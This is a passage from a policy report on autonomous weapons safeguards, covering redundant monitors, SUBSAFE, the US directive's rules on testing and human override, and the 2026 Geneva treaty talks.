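Backups can also fail together. When a tsunami hit Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, waves more than 40 feet high came over its 30-foot walls and disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators, which stood on low ground. If the generators had failed independently, each with a one-in-ten chance, the chance of losing at least 12 would have been about one in 85 billion.

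Even independent safeguards involve a trade-off. Suppose a monitor misses one wrong attack in 100 and also blocks one justified shot in 100. A designer could combine several such monitors in different ways:

| Arrangement | Wrong attacks allowed | Justified shots blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two monitors, either of which can block | 1 in 10,000 | About 2 in 100 |
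| Two monitors, which must both agree to block | About 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three monitors, two of which must agree to block | About 3 in 10,000 | About 3 in 10,000 |

Adding a second monitor reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A third reduces both, but only if the monitors' errors are independent. If all three use the same identification friend or foe (IFF) receiver, a fault in that receiver affects them all.

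Redundancy is most useful when the sources of information differ. In 1979, officers at NORAD, the American centre that watches for missile attacks, at first believed that a Soviet attack had begun because a training tape had been left in a computer. The early-warning radars, which did not depend on the tape, showed that the alarm was false.

### SUBSAFE and high-reliability organisations

High reliability theorists reply that good organisations can manage these complications. Scharre says these organisations have highly trained people who stay alert to the risk of failure and keep learning from near-accidents.

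His main example is SUBSAFE, the programme the US Navy set up after losing the submarine USS Thresher in 1963. It sets safety requirements for design, materials, construction and testing. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the following 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion, with 99 men aboard. The Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and no certified submarine had been lost.

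At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, and the chance of losing at most one would have been about one in 40,000. The risk had clearly fallen, but submarines and their crews changed in many ways over the same period, so the improvement cannot be credited to SUBSAFE alone. Sullivan also said the evidence indicated that the programme would not have prevented the Scorpion's loss, so it does not cover every way a submarine can be lost.

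Scharre doubts that militaries could apply the same standards to autonomous weapons across many services and countries. Submarine accidents, for example, have been far more common in the Soviet and Russian navies. Even an organisation with strong reasons to be careful can become lax. In 2007 an American B-52 bomber flew between two bases carrying six nuclear weapons without its crew's knowledge, and nobody noticed until the next day.

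The comparison is also imperfect because a submarine must withstand the sea, while a weapon faces an enemy who will study it for flaws, and the weapon's software may change every few months. Learning from near-accidents is probably the practice that transfers best, provided the weapon records what happened. In 2003, none of the data recorders in the Patriot battalion that killed White was working.

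### Agreements between rivals

No organisation can control how an enemy's weapons will react to its own. Scharre therefore calls for states to be more open about their plans for autonomous weapons and to agree on "rules of the road". He notes that states have cooperated before to limit or ban weapons they considered destabilising, including anti-ballistic missiles and intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

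Rivals could agree on a limit without revealing their software. In the earlier example of two countries patrolling the same sea, the number of drones grew because each side sent up more than it detected. If each agreed never to fly more drones than it detected, the numbers could not grow, and each side could check the other's compliance by counting its drones. But if both radars overcounted by 10 per cent, the fleets would still grow by 21 per cent a round.

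Agreements about communication have a different limit. During the false alarm of 1983, Soviet leaders could have used the hotline to ask Washington whether it had launched missiles. But as Scharre points out, the Americans would have denied a real attack too, so a denial would have been worthless. Messages help more when they arrive before a crisis or when the other side can check them. In 1995, Russian commanders briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile, and President Yeltsin discussed a response with them. Advance notice can prevent such an alarm if it reaches the radar operators.

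Rivals may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Scharre observes that a weaker state, or one whose survival is at stake, may logically take bigger risks. Blanchard and colleagues want a shared method for assessing the risks of autonomous weapons, but concede that it is hard to say whose risk tolerance should count internationally.

### Which failures each safeguard covers

| Safeguard | What it can stop with nobody watching | What it misses but a person might catch |
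|---|---|---|
| Limits on time, area or shots | A long series of wrong attacks | A wrong attack within the limits |
| Fixed no-fire zone | An attack on a mislabelled friend inside the zone | An attack on a friend who has strayed outside it |
| Run-time monitor | A command that would take a drone over a border | A wrong target on the permitted side |
| Automatic pause | Rapid escalation between programs | A wrong attack before the pause |
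| Agreement with a rival | Escalation from patrols or routine launches | A rival's attempt to exploit the agreement |

In Serbia in 1999, the church stood at coordinates that headquarters had supplied, so limits on area, time and number of shots would not have stopped the weapon from hitting it. The weapons officer saved it because he recognised a steeple. When the Tornado was shot down, the Patriot crew had believed a false label, but a fixed corridor could have protected the aircraft whatever the display showed.

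It is hard to decide whether a commander should be able to override a safeguard, because either could be wrong. Iran Air 655 was inside its normal air corridor when the USS Vincennes shot it down in 1988. A no-fire zone along that corridor would have blocked the missiles, but Captain Rogers believed he faced an F-14 and would probably have overridden it. A zone he could not override would have saved the passengers, but it would also have protected a real F-14 that used the corridor to attack his ship.

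## What rules on autonomous weapons say about testing and override

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires extensive testing but does not require that a person be able to stop every weapon. The US Department of Defense issued it in 2012 and revised it in 2023. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although governments have been discussing one in Geneva for more than a decade.

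The directive covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets a person has selected. It excludes mines, cyber weapons and unarmed aircraft and vehicles, but an interaction failure can begin in the excluded equipment. For example, a software fault in an unarmed radar aircraft could put a false track on a ship's display, and the ship could then fire.

### What the tests have to establish

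Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments", even against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must therefore behave predictably, but the directive does not specify how predictably. The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which the directive says does not mean never firing.

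A programme could accept 3,000 trials without a failure or require three million, which by the 3/*n* rule would make the upper bound on the failure rate a thousand times lower. The directive has an under secretary oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which suggests that the Pentagon had not settled them by 2023.

The directive also requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which is the closest it comes to mentioning interaction failures. Testers can't list behaviour nobody has anticipated, but they can run the assembled weapon for a long time and investigate anything odd. The directive does not specify how long to run it, how many weapons to run together, or whether to include allied systems.

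Any change made after the first operational tests needs further testing, to check that it has not weakened critical safety features. Here the directive refers to a system's "operating state", which is its status at a given moment, and its "state transition matrix", which records which states can follow which. A simplified Patriot battery might have a computer set to manual or automatic and launchers on standby or ready. It would have four states, each of which could change to any of the other three, so testers could easily try all 12 transitions.

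However, the matrix is useful only if engineers put the right facts into it. None of the 12 transitions would look dangerous unless the testers also recorded whether the computer had selected a target. Adding that fact doubles the number of states to eight and raises the number of transitions to 56. One of them is the change that killed Lieutenant White in 2003, when the launchers went from standby to ready while the computer was on automatic with a target selected.

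The armed services must also monitor weapons in use for changes in their surroundings that call for new tests. In principle, this could catch the problem in the earlier example, where a ship starts dropping "friendly" labels because an update has made aircraft report less often. But the ship itself has not changed, so someone would have to tell the people responsible for its software about the aircraft's new reporting interval.

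The Pentagon's independent test office handles much of this work. The directive makes the office's director responsible for standards for realistic operational tests, for the data that programmes collect after deployment, and for deciding which changes need more testing. The 2025 cuts left the office with the same duties but fewer people to carry them out.

### When an engagement does not go as intended

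The US Department of Defense requires each weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, the weapon itself must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack radars inside a 20-kilometre square within two hours. If headwinds delay it past the two hours, it must abandon the attack or request permission to continue. A drone that has lost its radio link can still comply by abandoning the attack, so the rule works even when no one can contact the drone.

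But the rule depends on the weapon detecting that something is wrong. When a Patriot battery fired on the Tornado in 2003, its missile reached the object on the display, in time and within range. The only error was the object's label, and nothing in the battery's software could have recognised that the engagement no longer matched its crew's intentions. The rule also does not mention lost links, so a weapon on Scharre's fail-deadly setting, which keeps attacking new targets after losing contact, might satisfy the rule as long as it stayed within its limits.

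### Whether a person must be able to stop the weapon

The directive's best-known sentence requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", so a design could meet this requirement by letting an operator approve each target, watch and step in, or choose when and where to launch a weapon that nobody can recall.

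The directive includes a power to stop the weapon in its definition of one type, the "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. This type is designed to give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements", even after a failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition of an autonomous weapon includes this type but is not limited to it, so the directive allows for others.

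| Type of weapon | Must operators be able to stop it once activated? | Senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, such as a homing missile fired at a target a person chose | Not explicitly | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending crewed bases and ships, or uncrewed vehicles, against objects such as missiles | Yes | No |
| Operator-supervised, for other lethal attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Unsupervised, using lethal force | Not explicitly | Yes |
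| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | Not explicitly | No |

Two other passages come close to a general requirement. One requires every covered weapon to have an interface with "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". A console that lets the crew switch off a function before launch might satisfy this, even if no signal can reach the weapon afterwards.

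The other passage is one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates. It calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is the strongest wording in favour of override, and a reviewer could reasonably cite it to reject an AI weapon that nobody could switch off. But the principle does not say whether a person must switch the system off, or how quickly it must be done. A weapon that shut itself down might comply, and so might a fleet that commanders could ground the day after an accident. The principle also applies only to AI capabilities, while Scharre's argument for a human fail-safe extends to complex software that follows written rules.

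Requiring an override in every weapon has practical drawbacks, since a radio link can reveal an attack or fail under jamming. But a military that gives up the override depends much more on its predictions of what the weapon will do. The directive does not set a higher testing standard for such weapons and relies on senior officials to ask for more testing.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military deploys it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials check the design and test plans before development. Before deployment, they check the test results, training and interface, and whether programmers can correct unexpected behaviour quickly enough.

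An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. Whether retraining a neural network counts as a substantial difference is a matter of judgment, because retraining can alter many of the weapon's decisions without changing its purpose.

The exemptions cover some of the weapons with the worst record of interaction failures. Air defences such as Patriot and Aegis probably fall into the exempt defensive category when they fire automatically under supervision at incoming missiles, though they must still meet the directive's rules on testing and interfaces. One sensible reason to exempt them is that militaries have used such weapons for decades and a crew under missile attack needs them. But the exemption rests on the assumption that supervision works. The battery in the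 damage example fired four missiles at friendly aircraft before its crew could stop it. It would count as operator-supervised only if four wrong attacks were an acceptable level of damage. The definition also depends on what the weapon is designed to allow, and requires no evidence of how fast real crews react.

The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force may cover some jammers. In the imaginary crisis at sea described earlier, a warship's automatic jamming led a coastal battery to open fire. A weapon that can't hurt anyone directly can still start an escalation, so reviewers should consider its effect on an opponent's software.

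The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate rules on testing, which presumably remain in force. A section of the defence act for 2026, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver, stating the reason, the weapon involved and the expected duration.

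Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the review, according to a report cited by Human Rights Watch. A Pentagon official asked about this in January 2023 declined to discuss individual weapons. The Pentagon may have held reviews in secret, exempted every weapon it wanted, or built none that needed a review. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, according to the service's *Defense Primer*.

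### The push for speed in 2026

President Trump's order of 5 June 2026 set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive, so newer wording may already exist. The order also requires a review every year, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The paper also proposes treating the whole chain of software, from detecting a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would address interaction failures better than reviewing one weapon at a time, although reviewers would have much more to examine.

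The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust and controllable. It defines controllability as being able to monitor how a system works and what results it produces, and to correct it when necessary. This requirement is broader than the directive's definition of a supervised weapon because it covers all the AI these agencies adopt, but weaker because the correction does not have to come before the damage. The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

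A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth. He worried that a hurried revision could speed up deployment, shorten testing or limit the use of human judgment, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks. His concern is plausible because the Pentagon's targeting doctrine had changed in the same direction in April. NDTV quotes the doctrine's prediction that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

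A 28 September memorandum on counter-drone weapons made a more specific change. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials must also accept test results and clearances from other services, and issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

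Avoiding duplicate tests saves time, and delay can be deadly too, as it was at Dhahran. Sharing clearances for single components is riskier, because a component that works safely in one service's network may behave differently in another's. The exception for new risks helps only when somebody recognises the risk beforehand.

Programmes also don't always follow the rules they already have. In a review published in October 2026, GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Officials from four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Some of the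 projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to judge the rest. But the uncertainty about monitoring is worrying, because monitoring is the main way to find failures that tests have missed.

### What counts as unpredictable

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants firmer rules. In November 2026 it urged states to adopt a binding agreement that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest, Anews reports. The American directive, by contrast, "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, made that point to Breaking Defense when the revised directive came out in 2023.

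How much the Red Cross proposal would ban depends on what has to be predictable. A person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will attack, or when and where. If that uncertainty made a weapon unpredictable, the ban would cover almost all autonomous weapons, including the automatic defences of ships. The Red Cross evidently means something narrower, since it would restrict some autonomous weapons rather than ban them. Anews describes its concern as the difficulty of predicting and limiting a weapon's effects.

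On that reading, limits set before launch can make a weapon more predictable. Suppose a drone may fire at most two missiles, within one hour, inside a marked area of sea. Perhaps nobody can predict which ship it will hit, but the worst case is two wrong attacks in that area. If ferries cross the area, two may still be far too many, so the user also has to know what else is in the area.

Unforeseen interactions create a harder problem, because a weapon that contains one can look predictable until it fails. The effect of the ban would therefore depend largely on who had the burden of proof. If developers had to prove that a weapon was predictable, many weapons that use neural networks might not qualify, since NIST regards the assurance of such systems as an unsolved problem. The ban might stop very few weapons if critics had to prove unpredictability instead, because they would seldom have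 the evidence before an accident.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, addresses control more directly by calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. This wording is ambiguous in the same way, because a person can control a weapon by predicting its behavior well, by being able to stop it, or by both. A rule meant to guarantee an override would have to require one explicitly and state how quickly it must work.

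### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed these questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts agreed on "elements for an instrument", as its final report calls them, but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. In a joint statement, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots urged states to spend one year negotiating a new protocol based on these elements.

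The treaty's review conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. It gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. The experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity.

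Supporters of binding rules think existing law is not enough. In October, 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex judgments the law of war requires, and warns that autonomous weapons could spread to armed groups and criminals. The three campaign groups add that agreeing on rules will be harder once militaries rely on the weapons.

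Opponents of binding rules answer that the law of war already applies. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, in its criticism of the 2023 directive, also listed Australia, China, India, Iran, Israel, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom among the states that had consistently resisted a binding agreement. All of these states were investing heavily in military AI, so they may also have wanted to remain free to develop such weapons.

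The opponents are right that these weapons are subject to the law. But the duty to take feasible precautions does not specify how many trials a military must run, what it must retest after an update or whether it must fit a stop control, and accidents often depend on those choices. A treaty could include rules on them, though other states would find it hard to check compliance. A supervised weapon can look exactly like an unsupervised one, and a software update could turn one into the other. Inspectors could more easily verify a limit on how many missiles a weapon carries than a promise that somebody is watching it.

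The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block a protocol that most of the others want. Stop Killer Robots has suggested moving the negotiations to the UN General Assembly if that happens. A treaty made there could have stricter rules, but the countries developing many of the weapons might refuse to join.
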